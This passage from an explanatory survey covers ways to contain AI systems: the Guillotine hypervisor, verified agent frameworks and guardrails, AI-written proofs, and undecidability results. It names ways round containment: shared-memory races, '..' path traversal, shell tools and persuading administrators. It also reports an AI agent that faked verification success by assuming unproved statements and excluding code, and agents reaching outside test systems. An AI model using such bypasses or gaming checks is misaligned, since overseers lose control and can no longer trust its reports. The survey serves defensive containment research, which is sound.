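*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) uses the opposite threat model, in which the adversary is the AI system itself. The system may study the machine it runs on, look for a way out, and try to improve itself. Guillotine is a hypervisor, which normally means software that runs other software in isolation and controls its access to the hardware. Mickens and colleagues extend the term to include the chips, the building and the law.

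At the hardware level, some processor cores run only the AI system and others run only the hypervisor. Each group has its own memory and caches. The AI cores have no wires to the hypervisor's memory, but the hypervisor cores can pause an AI core, inspect its registers and memory, run it one instruction at a time, or switch it off. Two programs on seL4 could communicate through a shared cache by timing their reads, and the separate caches close that channel.

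The AI cores can't reach the network, disks or GPUs directly. To use one, the AI system writes a request in a small area of memory that the AI cores share with the hypervisor cores, and signals a hypervisor core. The hypervisor examines the request, operates the device itself if the request is acceptable, and puts the result in the shared area. A circuit limits the rate of these signals, so the AI system can't overwhelm the hypervisor with them.

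The hypervisor passes what it observes to a detector that looks for misbehaviour. Depending on the detector's verdict or a decision by the administrators, Guillotine can apply increasingly severe restrictions:

1. *Standard.* The normal rules apply.
2. *Probation.* The hypervisor restricts or records more of the AI system's inputs and outputs.
3. *Severed.* The AI system loses access to all devices, but investigators can still examine it.
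4. *Offline.* Switches cut the power and disconnect the cables.
5. *Decapitation.* The cables are physically damaged and need replacing.
6. *Immolation.* Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the machines.

Seven administrators control these levels from a separate console. It takes three votes to increase the restrictions and five to relax them. If the console and a hypervisor core lose contact, the system goes offline automatically.

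Mickens and colleagues also want laws that require dangerous AI systems to run on such machines, with regular inspections and formal specifications for building the machines.

### Proving that there is no way round the hypervisor

The separation of the two memories is an unusually good subject for proof. Engineers can treat the netlist as a map of components and connections, and check this statement:

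*every path from an AI core to the hypervisor's memory passes through a hypervisor core.*

A program can delete the hypervisor cores from the map and search for any path that remains. This needs no solver, and the result holds whatever the AI system does. Unlike memory protection, this approach doesn't rely on correct firmware settings or an up-to-date address cache. The two groups of cores would still need electrical and thermal separation, which the netlist can't show.

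The same kind of search can show that every command to a device comes from a hypervisor core. The software on that core must then handle the request properly:

*if the hypervisor sends a command to a device, it has checked that exact command.*

This is easy to get wrong when both sides can write to the shared memory. Suppose the AI system asks to send 100 bytes over the network. The hypervisor reads the request and approves it, but before the hypervisor acts, the AI system changes the 100 to 10,000. If the hypervisor reads the number again, it will send 10,000 bytes. To prevent this, the hypervisor should first copy the request into its own memory, then check and use only the copy. A proof can catch such mistakes only if the arbitrary-output assumption covers the shared memory and its contents can change at any moment.

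Mickens and colleagues say Guillotine's hypervisor should be formally verified, and cite seL4 as evidence that this is possible. They accept that verification would be slow. The hypervisor could be simpler than most, because it doesn't have to share processor cores between programs or decide which one runs next.

GPUs complicate this plan because they do most of the computing for a large AI system, but Guillotine treats them as devices on the hypervisor's side. Mickens and colleagues don't explain how they would restrict a GPU's direct memory access, and seL4's proofs don't solve this problem either. The map of connections would therefore have to include the GPU and show that it can't reach the hypervisor's memory.

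The hypervisor can also stop the AI cores from creating or changing machine code. Mickens and colleagues hope this will prevent the AI system from improving itself, but it would only stop the system from adding new instructions to its program. As the one-instruction computer showed, a fixed program can still carry out new instructions that it reads as data. Protecting the AI system's weights as well would help, but a system that can write notes and read them later can still change its behaviour.

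### What Guillotine still has to trust

The detector is the largest unproved part of the trusted base. Mickens and colleagues treat it as a black box and suggest several ways to build one, such as filtering the AI system's outputs or interrupting it when its internal activity looks dangerous. A proof could show that every message is held until the detector has classified it, but not that the classification is correct.

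Mickens and colleagues trust the administrators only partly, because the AI system might manipulate them. It would need to win over five of the seven to relax the restrictions or to block stricter ones, which any three can impose. Engineers could easily prove that the console counts votes correctly, but not that the administrators will resist persuasion.

Guillotine also relies on tamper detection, in case the AI system persuades a technician to alter the hardware or connect additional hardware. This protection depends on physical tests and inspections, as does the enclosure around a flexHEG.

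Mickens and colleagues also want to keep the details of the hypervisor secret from the AI system. Secrecy could slow an attack, but a proof shouldn't depend on it, and seL4's proof doesn't. It would also be hard to maintain, because the AI system could learn about the hypervisor by timing its responses to different requests.

### From papers to working hardware

The 2025 papers present both proposals as designs. Mickens and colleagues report neither a working version of Guillotine nor a proof about one, and Petrie's paper on off-switches describes hardware that designers would still have to build into future chips. FlexHEG had a prototype that monitored a chip through detailed measurements of its power use, but this was far short of an interlock that can stop a chip.

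Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs to be ready for large data centres by 2027. They thought a dedicated project costing $10 million to $100 million might deploy them in two to four years if the parts could be added to existing machines. For hardware built into the AI chips, they estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years from the time a manufacturer started work until the new chips replaced the old ones in leading AI development. Even if a manufacturer had started when they published their report in April 2025, the new chips would not replace the old ones before about the end of 2028.

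## An agent framework proved safe for any AI output

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on the world, for example by reading files or sending messages. The AI system itself only produces text. An ordinary program called an agent framework reads the text, carries out the action it specifies, and returns the result to the AI system. The framework is therefore between the AI system and everything the system can affect, as Guillotine's hypervisor would be.

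Moon and Varshney proved that a small framework of this kind obeys a written policy whatever the AI system outputs. As far as they know, nobody had proved this for an agent framework before. Their proof is about software, but the theorem behind it could apply equally well to a circuit.

### Actions and events

The framework accepts only a few types of action, such as "read the file at path p" or "call tool t". A short program called a parser turns the AI system's text into one of these actions.

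Moon and Varshney wrote their proof in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier uses an SMT solver. The program represents the AI system as a procedure with no body and specifies only that it returns some action, so the verifier has to check how the framework responds to every possible action. The arbitrary-output assumption therefore covers every action of the permitted types, with any path or tool name, just as it covered every 64-bit word for the instruction gate.

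An action is only a request. The framework's response, such as reading a file, is a boundary event. If the framework refuses a request, the event is "no effect". The policy has to apply to events, because nothing stops the AI system from requesting something forbidden.

The policy is a formula Π(s, a, e, s′) that is true if a step is acceptable. Here s is the framework's state before the step, a is the action, e is the event and s′ is the state after the step.

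### The containment theorem

The proof uses two descriptions of the framework. The specification is short and describes only what matters for safety. The implementation is the detailed program. Each has its own version of the policy. Moon and Varshney define which states and events of the two descriptions match, and then require three things:

- *Start.* The two starting states match.
- *Step.* Suppose the two states match and the implementation responds to action a with some event. Then the specification can respond to a with a matching event, and the new states match too.
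- *Policy.* If two steps match and the specification's step satisfies its policy, the implementation's step satisfies the implementation's policy.

Together these mean that the implementation refines the specification, much as seL4's C code refines its specification. The theorem is then:

*If the specification satisfies its policy for every sequence of actions, and the implementation refines the specification, then every step of the implementation satisfies its policy, whatever AI system chooses the actions.*

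The proof is by induction on the steps of any run of the implementation, with actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on. The starting states of the implementation and the specification match. If their states match before some step, then by the step condition the specification can take a step with the same action, after which the states match again. The specification therefore has a complete run with the same actions. That run satisfies the specification's policy at every step, because the specification is safe for every sequence of actions. By the policy condition, the implementation's run is then safe at every step too.

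The theorem covers every possible sequence of actions, so it holds whether the AI system chooses its actions at random or plans them using everything that has happened so far.

### A run of three steps

Suppose a framework may read files only in the folder /work and may call only one tool, a search engine. The implementation keeps a single history of its actions, while the specification keeps separate lists of files read and tools called. Their states match if splitting the history by type gives those two lists.

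| Step | Action | Event | History afterwards | Specification's lists afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read /work/notes.txt | file read | notes.txt | files: notes.txt; tools: none |
| 2 | read /etc/passwd | no effect | notes.txt | files: notes.txt; tools: none |
| 3 | call search | tool call | notes.txt, search | files: notes.txt; tools: search |

At step 2, the AI system asks for a file outside /work. The framework refuses, so neither state changes and the two still match. The AI system can continue with step 3.

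Suppose a bug makes the implementation read /etc/passwd. The specification permits only reads inside /work, so it has no event that matches this read. The step condition fails, and Dafny rejects the proof before anyone runs the program. The verifier checks every path, so nobody has to think of testing /etc/passwd.

### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, an open-source framework of about 100 lines. In PocketFlow, an agent is a set of tasks connected by arrows, and a loop moves from one task to the next according to the action each one returns. The version they verified has four types of action. They proved three properties:

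- Every file the framework reads is inside a chosen workspace folder.
- Every tool it calls is on an approved list.
- The number of steps never exceeds a fixed limit.

AI systems wrote most of the formal material. A seven-stage program used two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, to read an agent's code, write the specification and the proof, and repair the proof when Dafny rejected it. Moon and Varshney ran this program four times on two sample agents, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions. Dafny eventually accepted every proof, and took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through an agent. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

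That is not much, but PocketFlow is tiny. Larger frameworks can have dozens of action types and more complex loops, and Moon and Varshney leave these for future work. Their proof covers a Dafny version of PocketFlow's loop, which a compiler translates into Python, so operators would have to run the translated version to benefit from the proof. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the translated version recorded only permitted events, but such tests would miss a forbidden effect that left no record.

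The theorem states the file property as `StartsWith(path, workspace_root)`. If this function compares text, as its name suggests, the path `/work/../etc/passwd` satisfies it for the workspace `/work`, because it starts with `/work`. But `..` means the folder above, so an operating system would open `/etc/passwd`. The framework would then have to simplify each path before checking it, or the proof could hold while the AI system reads any file on the machine.

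### A property about an empty list

Moon and Varshney found a worse problem in their own results. Their program starts from a template that contains the three properties and the lists they refer to, including a list of tool calls. The document agent made no such tool calls. It kept its own lists of documents read and approved documents, and the template had no place for either list.

In one mode of the program, the AI system writing the specification could see the agent's code. The template had no list of documents, so the system left the list of tool calls empty at every step. "Every tool call is on the approved list" is true of an empty list, so Dafny accepted it, but the proof showed nothing about which documents the agent could read.

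In the other mode, the AI system had to write the property without seeing the code. It used the list of tool calls to represent the list of documents, and so proved that every document was on an approved list. Moon and Varshney had hidden the code to stop the AI system from writing a specification that merely described what the code did, but in this case hiding it also prevented the empty proof.

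Their program had two checks meant to reject meaningless specifications. One removed most of the proof's contents, the other added a deliberate mistake, and each confirmed that Dafny then rejected the proof. The empty property passed both checks because the changes affected other parts of the proof. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each property applies to something in at least one possible run. For the document agent, a solver could look for a run in which the list of tool calls has at least one entry. If no such run exists, the property is empty.

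### What a more capable AI system could change

Like the instruction gate's proof, the theorem holds for both weak and superhuman AI systems, because it covers every action either could choose. This is an advantage over training an AI system to behave well or monitoring its reasoning, since a more capable system might learn to defeat those methods.

However, the theorem protects the outside world only if effect exclusivity holds, meaning that nothing bypasses the framework. An agent that can call Python directly or exploit a bug in the operating system can bypass it. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that gave ordinary programs full control of the machine and went unnoticed for nearly a decade. They also leave out hardware faults, as the seL4 proofs do.

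They argue that the remaining assumptions concern ordinary code and so don't weaken as AI systems improve. A flaw like Copy Fail is either present or absent, whatever the AI system can do, but a more capable system is more likely to find it, so relying on the assumption becomes riskier. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that agents they were testing had reached outside systems, in some cases because the test environments were misconfigured. These are the developers' own reports, but they suggest that effect exclusivity can fail in practice.

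A more capable system can also do more harm with the actions it's allowed, for example by writing a more convincing fraudulent email.

### How a shell command empties the guarantee

Many agents have a tool that runs shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system. If an operator adds this tool to the approved list, the AI system can ask the framework to run `cat /etc/passwd`, which prints the file that the framework refused to read in the three-step run.

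The theorem still holds. The event is a call to an approved tool, so it satisfies the rule about tools. The framework itself doesn't read a file, so the rule about files doesn't apply. With another command, the AI system could send the contents to another computer, or write a new program and run it. It could do anything the operating system allowed without violating any of the three properties.

Checking the text of each command can miss a harmful one, because a command can build another command out of harmless-looking pieces. The one-instruction computer had the same problem, because its gate approved every instruction without limiting what the program did as a whole. A separate isolation layer, such as an seL4 partition, could limit what the shell does, but then the protection comes from that layer and its proofs.

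A narrower tool than a shell keeps more of the guarantee. For example, the operator could provide an action that runs a project's tests and returns the number that failed. The tests must run in isolation, since the AI system may have written the code being tested. The operator has to decide which actions the agent needs, because each general-purpose tool makes the theorem less informative.

### The same theorem for a circuit

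The theorem requires only states, actions, events and steps. A circuit has all of these, so the theorem can apply to hardware as well as software. The table compares PocketFlow with a circuit that lets an AI program write only to memory addresses from lo to hi.

| Part of the theorem | PocketFlow | Memory circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Action | a request of one of four types | any pattern of bits on the input wires |
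| Event | a file read, a tool call or no effect | a write that reaches memory, or no effect |
| Step | one pass through the loop | one clock tick |
| Implementation | a Dafny program | a register-transfer description |
| Policy | workspace files, approved tools, step limit | addresses from lo to hi |
| Also trusted | parser, Dafny, Python, operating system, processor | synthesis tools, factory, chip, firmware that sets lo and hi |

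PocketFlow relies on a parser to turn text into an action, and an AI system might find text that the parser handles incorrectly. The circuit is simpler in this respect. It needs no parser because every pattern of bits on its input wires counts as an action.

Effect exclusivity is also easier to investigate in a circuit. Engineers can search the netlist for a path from the AI program's processor core to memory that avoids the checker, as they could for Guillotine. Nobody can search a whole Python installation and operating system so thoroughly. But the search covers only wires, and Rowhammer changes memory without a write, so memory can change even when the circuit's only event, in the theorem's terms, is "no effect".

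Other changes make the proof harder. PocketFlow handles one action at a time, but several cores and devices may use memory during the same clock tick. Each action then has to include all of their inputs, and the proof must cover every combination.

Timing also matters more. If the circuit takes two ticks to refuse a write and one to permit it, another program may be able to detect the difference, so it isn't quite accurate to say that a refused write has "no effect". The policy could require the same timing in both cases. Proving more broadly that nothing leaks through timing would require comparing two runs, as in the processor proofs, but this theorem covers only one run at a time.

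The circuit's policy is also much cruder, because a memory circuit receives only addresses and data and can't distinguish a search from an email, as PocketFlow can. An operator could use both, so that the framework limits the types of action and the circuit protects the memory that holds the framework. The circuit's proof would then support part of the framework's assumption that nothing bypasses it.

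### Two other systems with machine-checked proofs

*The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) describes a separate program (not an operating-system kernel) that must approve an agent's actions. Requests pass through four checkpoints before they reach it. The system fails closed, meaning that the agent can't act if it can't contact the kernel and won't start if the kernel is missing.

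The proofs are about failing closed. Dobrin and Chmiel used Z3 to show, for a simplified description of the system, that a correctly configured checkpoint lets an action through only if the kernel approved it and no communication error occurred. They then used Kani, a verification tool for the programming language Rust, on a function in the real code that decides whether to try the kernel again after a series of failures.

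The function has only twelve possible inputs, so an ordinary test can cover them all, and Dobrin and Chmiel include one that does. The Kani proof is sound but adds little to that test. The code that decides whether an action is allowed matters more, and they tested it but did not prove it correct. They also tested the code that signs approvals. In one experiment, an adversary built to escape made 704 attempts to change the system's safety-critical parts, and the kernel rejected them all. Dobrin and Chmiel rightly describe this as evidence about the attacks they tried, not a proof that no attack works.

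Their threat model treats the agent as untrusted but trusts the host machine, the network arrangements and the systems that store the operator's keys. It excludes:

- manipulation of the AI system through its inputs
- harmful text in its outputs
- information that leaks through the pattern of approvals and refusals
- attempts to overload the kernel
- misuse of keys by the operator's own staff

Effect exclusivity is again an assumption. An installation fails a checklist if it is missing a checkpoint, and a background program looks for actions that bypassed one, but no proof shows that the checkpoints cover every path.

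Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, run the Z3 solver before every action instead of proving a framework correct in advance. The agent submits the action in a fixed format, and the solver looks for a resulting state that is consistent with the current state, the action and a list of safety rules. If there isn't one, the system blocks the action.

Wu and colleagues' main example is an agent that may transfer at most 500 a day. If the agent tries to send 300 twice in one day, a filter that checks each transfer separately would allow both. Their system keeps a running total, which the second transfer would bring to 600, over the limit. None of the attacks in their transfer experiment succeeded, and the solver took an average of 0.44 milliseconds. They present the experiments as illustrations, not as a measurement of security.

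They also prove by induction that every state the system reaches obeys the rules. The proof depends on what the solver checks. Another rule in the example allows a daily limit other than 500 only if the agent's privilege level is at least 10. The written description of a limit change gives the new limit and the total, but not the privilege level afterwards. If the solver could choose that value freely, it could choose 10 and allow the change for an agent whose level is really 1. The proof assumes the level stays the same, so the prototype presumably requires this. It would be safer to ask the solver whether the action could lead to a forbidden state, and block the action unless the answer is "unsatisfiable".

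The proof also assumes that the running total never falls, but the written rules don't exclude negative amounts. If the format allowed them, an agent could transfer −1,000 and then 1,500, and the total would be exactly 500.

Wu and colleagues assume that the AI system knows all the rules and may be superhuman, but that it can't bypass the checker, alter the rules or tamper with the solver. They also exclude physical attacks and side channels, and assume that the submitted action accurately describes what will happen. They acknowledge that an AI system can exploit any gap where the operator forgot to write a rule.

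### Proofs written by AI systems

The effort a proof required used to be a strong reason not to attempt one. Even small changes to verified software were laborious. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites the seL4 team's report that adding one feature to the kernel took about a person-year of further proof work. It also describes a study of large proofs in which the length of a proof grew roughly with the square of the length of the statement, so a statement twice as long needed a proof about four times as long.

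AI systems have very quickly reduced the effort that verification takes. In his November 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported success rates for AI-written verified code of 82 percent in Dafny, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) found that a general coding agent, given a whole statement to prove, did better than systems designed for proofs.

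The largest result so far is probably in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026). Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to verify xv6, a small operating system that MIT uses for teaching. The work took 102 days, including building the proof framework. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code and the proof has about 1.6 million, or about 240 lines of proof per line of code, compared with about 19 for seL4's refinement proof. A proof checker called Rocq confirms every step, so nobody has to read the whole proof.

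The xv6 proof covers several things that the seL4 proofs assume, including the boot code, the assembly code, the address cache and direct memory access by the disk controller. It also applies to the compiled program, so it doesn't rely on the compiler. The kernel stays safe even if a user runs any unverified program, including an AI program.

Unlike seL4's confidentiality theorem, the proof doesn't show that one program's data stays hidden from another. It also relies on a description of RISC-V hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official RISC-V description, along with 11 in xv6.

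The researchers planned the overall approach to the proof themselves and helped design the intermediate specifications. Their instructions to the AI agents were about three times as long as their paper.

### Correct proofs of the wrong thing

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives the clearest account of what can go wrong. AI agents wrote and verified a collection of security software, including encryption and secure messaging, and the verifier proved all 49,280 required statements. Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less work than writing comparable proofs by hand, but this figure comes from a single comparison, in which a junior developer needed about six weeks and the supervisor about six hours. For most of the software, the proofs show only that it won't fail with certain errors, such as reading outside an array, not that it computes the right result.

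In one program, the agent combined the inputs for an encryption key in the wrong order. Every proof still succeeded because nobody had specified the order. The mistake appeared only when the program tried to exchange an encrypted message with OpenSSH, a widely used program that follows the same standard. A containment policy usually has no independent program to compare it with, so a similar mistake might go unnoticed for much longer.

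An agent also cheated by telling the verifier to assume some statements it couldn't prove, then reporting success. Philipp noticed this and forbade it, but the agent later excluded pieces of code from verification. An automatic ban on exclusions wasn't practical, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to be excluded. A person therefore needs to inspect the list of assumptions and exclusions, however long the proof is.

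People can at least concentrate on a small part of the material. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) describes an AI system that turned two written proofs into machine-checked ones of about 2,000 lines each, for about $140 each. The reviewers spent their time on the definitions and theorem statements because the proof checker had already checked the rest. The cost may fall further, as *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) reports savings of up to 30.9 percent over the best previous method on problems that both could solve.

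It's therefore reasonable to accept a proof from an untrusted AI system if a trusted checker accepts it and a person has inspected its assumptions. Those checks aren't enough for a specification, because a checker can't tell whether it forbids everything it should, and an AI system trying to escape could deliberately leave something out. A person can read PocketFlow's three properties in a minute. But a reviewer also has to read how the specification keeps its lists, because that's where the mistake was in the document agent, even though all three properties looked correct.

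## A theorem that containment cannot be decided

The theorem about PocketFlow holds whatever AI system chooses the actions. The proofs in the earlier cases are consistent with a widely reported paper that seems to rule out such guarantees. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue that no program can reliably tell whether a superintelligent machine will harm people. Their theorem about harm is correct, but the earlier proofs concern a different question.

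### From harm to the halting problem

The machine in the paper runs a program R on an input D, which describes the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the result. Alfonseca and colleagues define two functions:

- *Harm(R, D)* answers yes if running R on D would harm humans, and no otherwise.
- *Control(R, D)* blocks the run if Harm answers yes, and allows it if Harm answers no.

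In the theorem, a machine is containable if some strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it otherwise. This is more demanding than keeping effects within a permitted set, because the strategy must also allow every harmless run, which rules out switching the machine off for good.

The proof depends on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly in every case. If one could, somebody could write a program G that reads the text of any program, uses the procedure to determine whether that program stops when given its own text, and then does the opposite. When G is given its own text, it runs forever if the procedure returns "stops" and stops if the procedure returns "runs forever", so the procedure is wrong in both cases.

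Alfonseca and colleagues turn a test for harm into a test for halting:

1. Suppose Harm always gives the right answer.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then calls HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people.
3. If T stops, HaltHarm reaches its second line and does harm. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets there and does none.
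4. Harm's answer about HaltHarm therefore reveals whether T stops on I.
5. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe, which is forbidden, if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has proved or disproved it, and running the program for a million steps finds no counterexample. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, so a working version of Harm would settle the question.

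So far the theorem is about arbitrary programs. To apply it to a superintelligent machine, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can simulate any program and that its language includes the operation HarmHumans().

### Rice's theorem

The same argument works for much more than harm. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, states the general result, which Henry Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of the function that a program computes, meaning which output it gives for each input:

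*A procedure can decide such a property for every program only if the property is trivial, meaning that all programs have it or none do.*

The proof starts with a property, such as "computes the square of its input", that some programs have but a program that never stops lacks. We can write a new program that runs T on I, ignores the result, and then squares its own input. The new program has the property if T stops, and lacks it otherwise because it never produces an output. Deciding whether the new program has the property would therefore again decide whether T stops. If a program that never stops does have the property, the same argument applies to the opposite property.

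Alfonseca and colleagues describe Rice's theorem as covering any non-trivial property of a machine, which is too broad. Fox points out that having exactly ten states is non-trivial, since some programs do and others don't, yet a procedure can decide it by counting the states. He distinguishes semantic traits, which depend only on the function a program computes, from syntactic traits, which depend on how the program computes it. Rice's theorem covers only semantic traits, so if being contained is a syntactic trait, the theorem doesn't settle whether a procedure can decide it.

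Fox is right about Rice's theorem. A program could write to forbidden memory and still return the same output as a harmless program, so "never writes outside its region" isn't a property of the function computed. But his correction doesn't make Harm decidable, because the HaltHarm argument doesn't use Rice's theorem and applies to any forbidden act that a program can carry out after running T.

### One procedure for all programs

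What Alfonseca and colleagues prove is that *no single procedure gives the correct answer, for every program and every input, to the question of whether harm will result.*

A particular program may still be easy to judge. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. It also draws an analogy with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, the seL4 team proved properties of one kernel without a method that works for all kernels.

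The assumption that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program is meant to close this gap. If a fixed program R can run whatever its input describes, then judging R on every input is as hard as judging every program. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That may be possible, but an argument for containment shouldn't depend on this restriction, because it would exclude AI agents that write and run code, which is much of what people now use agents for.

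### Finite machines

The halting problem assumes unlimited memory, which real machines don't have. A machine with b bits of memory has 2^b possible states. If it receives no further input, within 2^b steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats a loop forever. A checker could run it that long and see whether it does harm. With inputs, the checker would have to search all the states the machine can reach, but there are still finitely many.

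For 20 bits that means about a million states. For a gigabyte of memory, the number of states has about 2.6 billion digits, so the search is possible only in principle. A time limit has a similar drawback. Pérez-Acle proves that any question about a program's first T steps is decidable, but that a checker which is always right must take nearly T steps on some programs, so it can't do much better than running them.

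In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that checking one fixed finite system is decidable, though it can be impractically slow. His main objection is that an AI system may change itself, so a guarantee would have to cover every finite system it might become. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can confirm all the statements that are true of every finite structure.

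This objection is weaker for a constraint in hardware. On a chip with fixed circuits, an AI system that rewrites itself only changes the contents of memory. The invariance argument for the write rule already covers all possible contents without searching through them. The objection applies if the system can move to other hardware, but then it has already got past the boundary.

### Blocking an act without predicting it

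The earlier proofs avoid the halting problem mainly because they don't predict what the program will try to do. For example, the processor lets a program write only to addresses 0x40 to 0x7F, and the forbidden act could be a write to 0x80. Somebody could load a version of HaltHarm that runs T on I and then writes to that address.

If T stops, the program attempts the write, and the circuit blocks it because 0x80 is greater than 0x7F. If T runs forever, the program never attempts the write. Memory outside the region stays the same in both cases, so nobody has to find out whether T stops. The Goldbach program could also run on this processor, with the write in place of opening the safe, and nobody would have to settle the conjecture.

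Two questions are easy to confuse here:

- *Will this program ever request a write outside the region?* No procedure can answer this for all programs, if memory is unlimited.
- *Will this processor ever carry out such a write?* The answer is no for every program.

On this processor, every program has the property "never writes outside the region", so the property is trivial in Rice's sense. The arbitrary-output assumption works for the same reason, since a proof that covers every possible request holds no matter which requests arrive.

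The circuit also removes the second assumption behind the impossibility result, at least for this one act. HaltHarm does harm only because it can always call HarmHumans(). A hardware boundary can make a particular operation unavailable to every program, but people still have to work out which of the remaining operations could do harm.

### Refusing whatever has no proof

A device can also inspect a program before running it, as Tegmark and Omohundro's GPU would. Such an inspection is sound if it never approves a bad program, complete if it approves every good one, and decidable if it always gives an answer. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) applies Rice's result to AI agents and concludes that no inspection of arbitrary programs can be all three for a rule such as "this agent stays within its refund limit".

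A containment device can be sound without being complete, which means it never approves a program that would perform the forbidden act but refuses some harmless ones. For instance, it could approve only programs whose text contains no instruction for that act, written in a language that doesn't let programs create new instructions as they run. Checking the text is quick, but the device would refuse harmless programs that contain the instruction and never reach it. Alfonseca and colleagues say that people must accept a small but positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. That is true of any inspection that always gives an answer, but all of its errors can be refusals of harmless programs.

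Pérez-Acle shows that every sound set of rules fails to approve some harmless program, and that this program needn't be much longer than the rules. His example contains a copy of the rules and checks whether they approve it. If they do, it opens the safe. Otherwise it does nothing. Sound rules can't approve this program, because it would then open the safe. The program therefore does nothing, so it is harmless even though the rules don't approve it.

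Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the difficulty comes from programs built to cause it, not from typical ones. This is fairly reassuring for containment, since refusing a program designed to defeat the device loses little. He suggests that a gatekeeper can use a checkable list that contains every program it must allow and none that it must refuse, instead of classifying every program.

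### What a monitor can enforce

The write circuit watches a program as it runs. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a device of this kind can enforce. He considered monitors that observe the steps of a single run and stop the program when it is about to break a rule. Such a rule has to meet three conditions:

- *It judges each run separately.* The monitor sees only the run in front of it.
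- *A violation is permanent.* The program might end at any moment, so the monitor can't allow a violation in the hope that later steps will make up for it.
- *Every violation shows after finitely many steps.* Otherwise the monitor would never have a moment at which to act.

These conditions define a safety property, so a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. One of Schneider's examples is the rule that a program may not send a message after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It starts in the first and moves to the second when the program reads a file. From then on, it stops the program at any attempt to send. A monitor of this kind can't enforce a liveness property such as "every request eventually gets an answer".

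A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. One example is the rule that nobody waits more than ten seconds for a resource. A violation occurs at a definite moment, but the monitor can't prevent it by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. For the same reason, a monitor couldn't force a chip to report to a regulator every 24 hours. But it could enforce the rule that the chip does no computing unless it has reported within the last 24 hours, because stopping the chip satisfies that rule.

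Schneider also assumes that the program can't tamper with the monitor and that the monitor sees every relevant step. A system may have many ways to send a message, some deep inside it, and the rule about files works only if "send" includes them all. This is the same requirement as Moon and Varshney's effect exclusivity.

### Rules that compare several runs

Limits on information flow fail Schneider's first condition. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, define a hyperproperty as a requirement on the whole set of runs a system can produce. For example, a rule that the average response time over all runs must be below one second can't be judged one run at a time, because a slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast. If the rule instead required each run's average to be below one second, each run could be judged separately.

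Another of their examples is a secret split into several parts, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. If there are three parts and a program reveals a different one in each of three runs, the secret gets out even though no single run reveals it. A monitor could catch this by keeping its records between runs, which in effect turns the three runs into one long run.

That remedy doesn't work for noninterference, because the run with a different secret never takes place. Engineers have to compare the two runs in advance. Clarkson and Schneider prove that if k runs are always enough to show a violation, engineers can combine k copies of the system into one larger system and prove an ordinary safety property of it. The check for leaks in Rocket Chip used two copies in this way.

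The alternative is a stricter rule that a monitor can enforce. Forbidding all messages after a file has been read prevents messages from leaking its contents, but it also blocks messages that have nothing to do with the file. Schneider warns that a stricter rule may forbid harmless runs and, in the extreme case, everything.

### The cost of a boundary that can be proved

People who think the impossibility result still matters usually argue that restricting an AI system enough to verify it would make it less useful. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling, but argue that such restrictions would defeat the purpose of a superintelligent machine. To help with epidemics or climate change, it would need general programs and detailed information about the world. An AI system sealed in a metal cage might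 be safe, but nobody would benefit from it. The 2016 version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* called containment impossible, while the 2021 version limits the claim to "total containment".

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy introduced the term "unverifiability" for the impossibility of fully verifying proofs, software or the behaviour of intelligent agents. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he treats it as a fundamental limitation that allows limited confidence in such agents at best. Gumbau Mezquita goes further, arguing that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, and that such a system is no longer general. He argues that every containment method gives up some generality, speed or exactness.

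These arguments are strong against any plan to certify what an AI system itself will do, but weaker against a boundary around it. The write rule restricts a program's effects but not what it computes, so how limiting it is depends on which effects people need.

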